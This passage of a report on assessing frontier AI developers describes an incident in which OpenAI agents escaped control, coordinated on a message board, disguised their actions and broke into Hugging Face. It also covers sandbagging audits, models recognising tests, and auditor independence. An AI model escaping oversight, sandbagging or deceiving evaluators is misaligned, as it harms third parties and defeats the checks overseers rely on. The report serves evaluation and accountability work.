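For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search for contact with the message board. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Other assessors could use the same check when a developer chooses the records,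 if they have another record to compare them with.

The investigators could not run the main model themselves or take data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also could not read most of what they received, so they relied heavily on AI agents, and sometimes took a while to notice the agents' errors. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial, but a more careful disguise would have been harder to spot.

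OpenAI set the dates under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, most of them about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's remedies, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigation therefore explains the incident but gives no verdict on whether OpenAI's controls were adequate beforehand or are adequate now.

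METR wants a thorough investigation of the causes to draw on much more than the transcripts and interviews that the team at OpenAI had, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would run the models in similar situations to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data to learn how often such incidents had happened before. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. The team at OpenAI could do none of these things.

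### Comparing the attack with earlier verdicts

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published two months before the attack, found it plausible that agents could start small rogue deployments, but not that they could hide a large one from an active investigation. The attack is an imperfect test of these findings, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and did not know what the agents were doing. Still, the first finding held up well. The second is harder to judge, because OpenAI shut the agents down soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July, but its investigations on 27 June and 5 July had not ended the problem.

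METR had also judged that agents were weak at stealth. That may have been true of these agents, which sent tens of thousands of messages through a company service, but weak stealth does not protect a company that is not watching or does not understand what it sees. The attack also gives assessors a reason to revise estimates based on tests of single agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

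OpenAI knew about the general danger. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and began her post with what had surprised her. Because even someone who studies these risks professionally was surprised, assessors should probably consider a wider range of outcomes, as well as raise their estimate of the probability of this kind of attack.

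### California's allegations

California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

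California says OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control over its agents, all of them in testing. According to KPBS, the state also says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

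OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports on the attack and to stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert started the investigation, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face.

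An assessor should not treat the allegations as findings, but can ask OpenAI for the list behind the figure of 80. The useful details are what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, how it discovered each case and how long that took. Eighty cases that staff stopped within minutes would be much less worrying than ten that nobody noticed for a month.

### When a verdict should lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and the conditions under which it remains valid. If a key assumption stops being true, the finding should lapse automatically, before the next audit. A finding about OpenAI's test environment might have been valid only for named models with a fixed list of tools, and only while agents could not contact one another through any shared service. OpenAI would then have had to treat the finding as void once staff saw the message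 board in May.

| Change | What the assessor should reopen |
|---|---|
| New model version | Capability and alignment results, and any monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning |
| New tools or permissions | Whether the environment still contains the model |
| Wider access | The assumed number and skill of attackers, and whether mitigations cover the new users |
| New attack | The measured effectiveness of every mitigation it might get past |
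| Incident or near miss | Every claim that relied on the failed control, and the developer's claims about detection |

The conditions should also cover what earlier models leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material from the earlier break-in still in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. An assessor who checked only whether the new model could break in without that material would have missed this.

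Automatic expiry could leave a developer without a valid verdict most of the time. If a verdict depends on ten conditions, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of changing in any month, the chance that all ten still hold is 60 per cent after one month and 21 per cent after three. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessors to report at least quarterly, but at that rate most verdicts would lapse before the next report. Assessors can reduce the problem by splitting a verdict into separate claims, each with its own conditions. A claim that depends on only two of the ten conditions would have a 74 per cent chance of remaining valid after three months, and the assessor could recheck it separately.

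### Whether continuous assessment is practicable

Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors examine subjects that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals, and review major releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would continuously check whatever changes fastest, including the model's behaviour and the settings of its safeguards.

The automated part looks feasible now. A program can confirm every hour that a filter is on, that agents' permissions have not changed and that a monitor is receiving data. OpenAI is adding checks like these to its research environment, and an assessor could ask to receive the results directly.

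Continuous in-depth investigation is much less realistic. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits to study an incident lasting about a week. Repeating that every week would cost about $21 million a year. Their transcripts also covered only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests. OpenAI could pay for this, but a nonprofit assessor probably could not. Cheaper computing would not solve the problem as long as people have to check the work of unreliable AI analysts.

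Reviews triggered by incidents, like legal deadlines for reporting them, also depend on someone recognising the incident. A developer that does not know its agents have attacked another company cannot call in an assessor. Where assessors are already on site, the developer could send them serious security alerts at the same time as it alerts its own staff. On 27 June, an assessor who received the alert could have asked why the test was still running.

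## How often assessors miss problems or disagree

Nobody knows how often assessors of frontier developers reach the wrong verdict. An incident can expose a mistaken approval, but many weak safeguards may never face a serious attack, so the mistake can go unnoticed for years. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, giving it to people who don't know what is wrong with it, and counting how often those people find the flaw.

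### Experiments with planted flaws

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran an auditing exercise in 2025, using a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Later that year AISI built on the idea and made the task harder by adding harmless models designed to look suspicious. The earlier exercise had no such models, so it could not show how often auditors wrongly flag a harmless model.

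In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models for AISI's exercise. Two were sandbaggers, which hid some of their ability during tests. The other three were harmless, though the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. A blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbaggers.

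The blue team had the models' weights and test transcripts. In the first phase, it spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to check the models' internal activity for signs of deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What it really did | Blue team's estimate of the chance of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
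|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to every sandbagger and no more than 50 per cent to every harmless model. It got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

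Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model. When a test question asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar answered 8, a believable mistake for a small model. When the prompt included a secret password, it counted 11.

When the blue team trained Cedar on a single correct answer, its scores rose sharply, revealing that it had been holding back. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, where later analysis suggested it would probably have caught Oak. But training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a rise did not prove that a model had been holding back. An assessor who only wants to know what a model can do can use the score after training without settling that question. This requires permission to train the model and someone who can write a correct answer, which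 for a weapons test means an expert.

Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate from ten models (five of them in a trial run) and one blue team. Even if the final five had been a random sample, two correct answers out of five would fit a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. The red team had also directly trained models to sandbag. A model that started sandbagging without such training might reveal why in its written reasoning, or it might adapt and be harder to catch.

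A larger experiment used an AI agent as the auditor, which makes audits easy to repeat. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, across 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

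The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed the target's internals did less well, and one meant to steer the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the agent, because it underused them, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. Knowing which tools an assessor has is therefore weak evidence of what the assessor will find.

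Success also depended heavily on how the flaw got into the model. The best tool worked in 86.6 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. It lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from examples and received the stronger training. Nobody knows which group a model with a flaw from ordinary training would resemble. The experiment also does not measure the rate of false alarms, because every model in AuditBench had a flaw to find. A real assessor who made ten guesses would have no known answer to check them against.

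### When a model recognises the test

Assessors can also misjudge a model that detects it is being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), such a model may behave better than it otherwise would because it is being checked, or worse because its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research found such remarks in up to a third of its runs when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming, which means covertly working against its developer or users. Anthropic reported a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. These figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

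Li and colleagues directly measure how well a model can tell tests from real use. They show it a transcript and ask up to five questions about which of the two the conversation came from. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test, so four out of five gives 0.8. They calculate the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

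Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored their predecessors. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found a best score of 0.83 across nine frontier models, and up to 0.95 on agentic tasks, though they used different transcripts and questions.

The method has its own errors. Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, and using a fixed set lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. Scores also depended on which model wrote a real-use transcript, which explained about 11 per cent of their variation. For example, every judging model rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like real use. Li and colleagues measure only whether models can recognise tests, not whether they act on that recognition.

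If a model behaved better when it recognised a test, assessors could greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. In 200 test scenarios, it would misbehave about twice (200 × 0.2 × 0.05) instead of ten times, and the assessor would report a rate of 1 per cent.

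Apollo Research ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo's statement that preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment but high levels of verbalised evaluation awareness. Apollo therefore did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. A LessWrong post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, complains that Anthropic treated this as "a procedural footnote" when it should have been "a flashing alarm". The complaint seems fair insofar as readers may take "found no egregious misalignment" as a pass, when Apollo had given no verdict either way. METR (2026) had similar doubts about tests of the same model but could still reach a verdict because it had other evidence.

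Counting how often a model mentions being tested may also become a less useful way to judge whether it can detect tests. By Anthropic's measure, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, but other analysis suggested that it could still often detect tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects such remarks to peak when models are capable enough to detect a test but not yet capable enough to avoid mentioning it.

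Assessors can partly address the problem of models recognising tests. Li and colleagues' software also scores individual benchmarks, so an assessor can drop or rewrite the ones that models recognise most easily. With access to a model's internals, an assessor can suppress the signals associated with recognising a test. Several research teams have found that this changes the model's behaviour, though the altered model is not quite the one the developer will release. Watching models in real use avoids the problem, but any harm may already have happened by then.

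### Comparing company ratings

Several groups rate the same developers from public documents, so anyone can check how far they agree.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered its July 2025 ratings, which used 65 criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the full method and applies it to twelve companies. Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A framework gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, and 50 if it deals with it moderately well but leaves important gaps. "We may" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scores each criterion first, and two others review all the scores.

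The researchers weight the criteria by how important they think each one is, then combine them into four groups that count equally: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. For Anthropic, this gives:

overall score = (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34 per cent

The version of Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 rewrite scored highest. The median was 18 per cent, and the lowest was Cohere's 8 per cent. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve companies had for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

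When two companies' scores are close, the weighting can change which one ranks higher. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, but if risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8 per cent to 21.0.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks, with 37 indicators in six domains that include harms that have already happened, whistleblowing and plans for extreme risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

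| Company | SaferAI, framework score (2025) | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only (July 2026) | Future of Life Institute, overall (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

The institute also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each, and failed DeepSeek and Mistral.

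For the five companies that both groups rated, the overall rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs and differ only on Meta and Google DeepMind. A third rater, AI Lab Watch, also scored Google DeepMind higher, at 20 per cent to Meta's 5. Stelling and colleagues, who ranked Meta higher, attribute the difference to what each rater counts. They credit only explicit commitments in the framework, and Meta's framework has more of these on modelling risks and on monitoring after release. The other two raters also consider evidence such as published research and model cards.

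This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to prepare the material on frameworks. A shared ranking also doesn't show which companies are doing enough. The institute gave three companies failing grades but concluded that even the best performers were far from adequate.

Readers will also find it hard to tell how much the graders within each group disagreed. SaferAI's researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a domain score of 2.0 could mean that every expert gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. The institute does describe one disagreement about governance at the lowest-ranked companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some experts found little to evaluate there, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation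 against whistleblowers. Both groups could help readers judge how reliable the ratings are by publishing each grader's scores from before any discussion or averaging.

Developers can object that ratings like these ignore work they have not disclosed, and both groups accept this limitation. The institute says it is hard to tell whether a company does little or just publishes little, and it does not grade the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose enough. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices they think companies should document publicly, so a low score still means that the framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management.

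Relying on public documents can also make a company look better than it is. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. Mistral, which releases its models openly, made a different objection when it came last in the institute's index. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, reports Mistral's view that the index does not suit its approach to developing models. Open release may justify using different criteria for safeguards that a user can remove, but it hardly explains why Mistral has not published a safety framework. Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey, which gave companies a chance to describe unpublished work.

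### What a pass is worth when assessors make mistakes

None of this evidence gives an error rate for real adequacy verdicts, but a hypothetical example shows how to use one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 safety programmes are inadequate, and an assessor correctly fails 75 per cent of those and wrongly fails 10 per cent of the rest. Then 150 inadequate programmes fail and 50 pass, while 80 adequate programmes fail and 720 pass.

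share of passes that are inadequate = 50 ÷ (50 + 720) ≈ 6.5 per cent

A pass therefore lowers the chance that a programme is inadequate from 20 to 6.5 per cent. A fail is less reliable, because 80 of the 230 programmes that fail, or about 35 per cent, are adequate. If the developers of those 80 delay a release because of the result, the delay is unnecessary.

The value of a pass depends as much on how common inadequate programmes are as on the assessor's skill. The table holds the rate of wrongful fails constant at 10 per cent.

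| Programmes that are inadequate | Inadequate among passes, if the assessor catches 75% | If it catches 50% | If it catches 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5% | 12.2% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 21.7% | 35.7% | 41.9% |
| 80% | 52.6% | 69.0% | 74.3% |

If the Future of Life Institute's experts are right that even the leading companies fall far short, the bottom row may be the realistic one. In that row, more than half of the passes given by even the best of these assessors would be wrong.

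A second assessor can help. Suppose that each programme in the original example must pass two equally good assessors who make independent mistakes. Only about 1.9 per cent of the programmes that pass both would be inadequate, but 19 per cent of adequate programmes would fail at least one review. The gain would be much smaller if both assessors relied on the same documents and tests. The developer may also be tempted to look for an assessor who will pass its programme, which is a problem of independence as much as of accuracy.

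To measure their own error rates, assessors could review mock programmes, some sound and some with planted faults. Estimating a 75 per cent catch rate to within about 10 percentage points would require roughly 72 faulty programmes. AISI's blue team spent 48 person-hours per model and got most of them wrong. At that pace, reviewing the 72 faulty programmes would take one person about two years, not including the sound programmes needed to measure false alarms. A group of assessors could share the work. They could also use AI agents for part of it, but the result would then apply only to assessments that use the agents in the same way.

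### Risks nobody thought to test

Even an assessor who catches nearly all known problems can miss a danger nobody has listed. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on their commitment to search for new kinds of risk, and all scored between 0 and 10 per cent. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve describes a process designed to find them. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts also criticised companies for defining dangerous capabilities too narrowly and not explaining how they choose which risks to test.

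Open-ended investigation, in which the assessor explores a model or a company without a fixed list of tests, should help with this. AuditBench offers some evidence. In one version, the agent could read summaries and transcripts from Petri, a tool that turned 106 starting instructions into long conversations with the target model. The agent did slightly worse overall with Petri, at 30.9 per cent, than with chat alone, but it found different things. It identified a planted tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone. An assessor would therefore do better to use both methods than to repeat either one.

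Sheshadri and colleagues think Petri's standard instructions limited its performance because those instructions mostly set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Even a broad search can be limited by its designers' assumptions about what might go wrong. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor elicits from a model can also depend on the context the auditor is given. Assessors could run several searches with different instructions.

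Looking more widely also produces more false alarms. AISI's blue team read transcripts without knowing what it was looking for, and harmless patterns in the models' behaviour helped convince it, wrongly, that some models were sandbagging. Assessors can guard against this by treating anything odd as a possible problem, writing down what they would expect to see if the problem were real, and testing that prediction on new data.

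Assessors can also estimate when a search is running out of new findings. Suppose they record 60 cases of unexpected behaviour and sort them into types, 12 of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next case will be of a new type at about 12 in 60, or 20 per cent. If they had recorded 300 cases and only six types appeared once, the chance would be about 2 per cent. But the estimate covers only behaviour that the search could have brought out. Assessors who talk to one model at a time could reach 2 per cent and still learn nothing about what a thousand copies would do with a shared message board.

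## Whether the assessor is independent and competent

The auditors who searched for planted flaws risked nothing by reporting them. An assessor that reports problems at a real developer may lose its next contract or its access to the next model, and that risk can bias its verdict even if it is skilled enough to find every problem.

Suppose an assessor earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects the work to continue for four years. If failing an inadequate programme brings a 50 per cent chance of losing all of that income, it costs the assessor $1 million on average (0.5 × 4 × $500,000). If the assessor passes the programme, there may be a 5 per cent chance that someone exposes the mistake and the assessor loses $5 million in other business, for an average cost of $250,000. Failing the programme becomes the less expensive choice if the developer cannot drop the assessor, or if the chance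 of exposure rises above 20 per cent.

Few assessors would make this calculation deliberately. The pressure is more likely to affect judgement calls, such as whether a weakness is serious enough to change the conclusion, and the assessor may not notice its effect. Fees are not the only source of pressure. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors may hold shares in an AI company or later take a job at one they assessed.

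Depending on developers for access can also weaken an assessor's independence. METR disclosed, in a report quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that working with unreleased models and getting some free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR says it takes no other payment from those companies or their employees, but a developer can still hurt it by withholding the next model.

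### The Code's definition and its exemptions

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines an "independent external" person or organisation as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. The assessor must also be free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions or making recommendations. Contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies are among the ways to ensure this.

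The definition does not set a threshold for financial dependence. An assessor could probably afford to stop working for a developer that provides 5 per cent of its income, but probably not for one that provides 60 per cent. "Operational" dependence is even harder to define. On a strict reading, it might cover any assessor that cannot do its main work without access to unreleased models, which would disqualify much of the field.

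To qualify under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in testing models, and appropriate information security. They must also have agreed to protect commercially confidential information if they need it. Only the requirement for expertise, skill and experience concerns competence at the assessment itself. To protect evaluators' tests, the appendix also bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without express permission.

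The Code allows a developer to go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. The second is when it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifies the evaluators it identifies, but still fails to appoint a qualified one. It must then consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, though the Code does not say how much to allow for it.

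The second exemption resembles a recommendation in the *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, that outside assessment be the default unless a four-week search finds nobody qualified. That allows for the possibility that qualified assessors may be scarce in a young field, but the developer writes the call for applicants and judges them. If the call offered a low fee and a week with the model, it might attract nobody suitable. Anyone reviewing a claimed exemption should therefore read the terms offered and ask why the developer rejected each applicant.

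### Who pays, and who can punish a finding

Changing who pays the assessor moves the power to punish an unwelcome finding, but rarely removes it.

| Who pays | Who can punish an unwelcome finding | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer, by ending the contract | Withhold access or narrow the next assessment |
| Philanthropy | Donors, by ending their grants | Withhold access |
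| A pooled industry fund | The fund's managers, or its contributors acting together | Withhold access or leave the fund |
| The state | Ministers or legislators, through the budget | Lobby them, or withhold access where the law allows |
| Insurers | The insurer, by hiring someone more lenient | Change insurer |

Having the developer pay the assessor is the simplest arrangement and the easiest to expand, because funding grows with the amount of work. It also lets the developer control the fee, the choice of assessor and what the assessor can access. A contract can make the fee independent of the verdict, but the assessor may still expect renewal to depend on the verdict.

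Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field. Donors can also have their own interests. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many assessors depend on a network of charities and billionaires with ties to the AI industry. A shared donor does not prove bias, but an assessor should disclose a donor's large stake in a company it assesses, as it would its own.

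Koivula and Tlaie propose instead that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a top company in 2025, that contribution would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million. With six equal contributors, a developer that left in protest would take away a sixth of the fund's money, which is a much smaller threat to an assessor than losing its only client. But if contributions were voluntary, the companies could jointly stop paying into a fund whose assessors kept giving them failing results.

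A state body does not need the developer's money, and a law can give it a right of access. But a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome a negative assessment either. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies to their own devices.

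Insurers have the best reason to want an accurate assessment, because they pay for some of the mistakes. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, the beginning of the TÜV inspection bodies. An AI insurer could offer lower premiums to developers that pass a credible assessment. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, unlike a boiler explosion, and that the incentive depends on strong liability law. An insurer also has little financial reason to distinguish a loss that would bankrupt it from one ten times larger, so it may give too little attention to the worst outcomes.

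### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on these incentives comes from factories in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed audit system.

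| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

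The researchers also sent the same engineers to a sample of the plants under the ordinary system to find out what auditors were doing there. In 29 per cent of cases, auditors had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The typical fee was less than the estimated cost of an honest audit, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

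Auditors in the reformed system were 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent, less likely to make a false report of compliance. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the result held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other, so the improvement was not just due to more honest firms joining. Average pollution at the plants in the reformed system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

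Gujarat's ordinary system for auditing industrial plants already had safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone repeated the auditors' measurements.

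More scrutiny may also achieve little if incentives don't change. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report on the same project, describes a separate test in which inspectors visited some plants about four times a year instead of two. The inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

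### What carries over to AI

The same firms reported differently under different rules in the experiment, which is a strong reason to examine an assessor's incentives as well as its staff's character. The experiment does not show which part of the reform mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and checks together. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

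Measurements would be harder to repeat in AI assessments than in emissions testing, where a second engineer can resample the same chimney with the same instrument. A second AI assessor can rerun an attack on a filter, but no instrument measures whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Checks could still catch an assessor that skipped tests, misreported scores or left out a bad result.

Checks on AI assessors would also need to be more frequent than checks on pollution auditors. If a pollution auditor filed 15 false reports, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check would be about 96 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁵). For an AI assessor that issued three verdicts a year, it would be only 49 per cent.

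Assigning assessors at random requires that they can replace one another. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and many of them specialise. A biosecurity group cannot take over an investigation of how well a company protects its model weights. A fund or regulator could choose at random among the qualified assessors for each task, but for some tasks there may be only one or two.

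The largest difference is legal. A Gujarat plant could lose its water and electricity if it failed to submit an audit, so it could not simply refuse its assigned auditor, whereas an AI developer in a voluntary system can. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take legal mandates for outside evaluation. Paying assessors centrally without giving them a right of access would therefore copy only part of the Gujarat reform.

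### Assessors in late 2026

METR refuses money from AI companies, which is among the clearest attempts at independence in the field. Under this policy, it could not take a fee from OpenAI for its part in the Hugging Face investigation. But the policy doesn't cover workplace or personal ties. METR disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since set up a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias".

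Commercial firms have more staff and do not rely on donors, but they may have other services to sell. Accenture, which Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator in September, also helps another part of Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR reported that the companies did not address the possible conflict in their announcements. Koivula and Tlaie recall a worse conflict at Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud.

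The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, has tried to set common rules. On 18 September 2026 it published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Among other things, the letter asks that:

- frontier companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, and have no other significant commercial business with them;
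- no payment or reward depend on what the evaluators find;
- evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest;
- companies use several evaluators and let them report disagreements; and
- evaluators be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

Accenture would meet the first condition only if its other work with Anthropic does not count as "significant". The letter allows developers to pay for assessments, so an evaluator could comply with the ban on rewards for findings and still worry that the developer won't renew its contract.

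The Forum also has an older standard for outside evaluations in general, called AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025. Its value is clearest when an assessment falls short, because disclosure lets readers discount the result. In its AEF-1 disclosure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio reported that it got four business days of testing, though OpenAI had agreed to five. SecureBio had already narrowed its scope to fit the schedule. The standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

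Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks AEF-1 leaves serious loopholes. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better drafting could fix these problems. He also objects that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access to pressure assessors, which no disclosure form could fix.

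Stricter rules on personal ties might leave assessors less competent. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. An assessment team with one former OpenAI researcher is less worrying than a team with no ties to the company and nobody who understands how it trains its models. The assessor can use that researcher's knowledge and have someone else make the final judgement.

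### The dismissals at OpenAI

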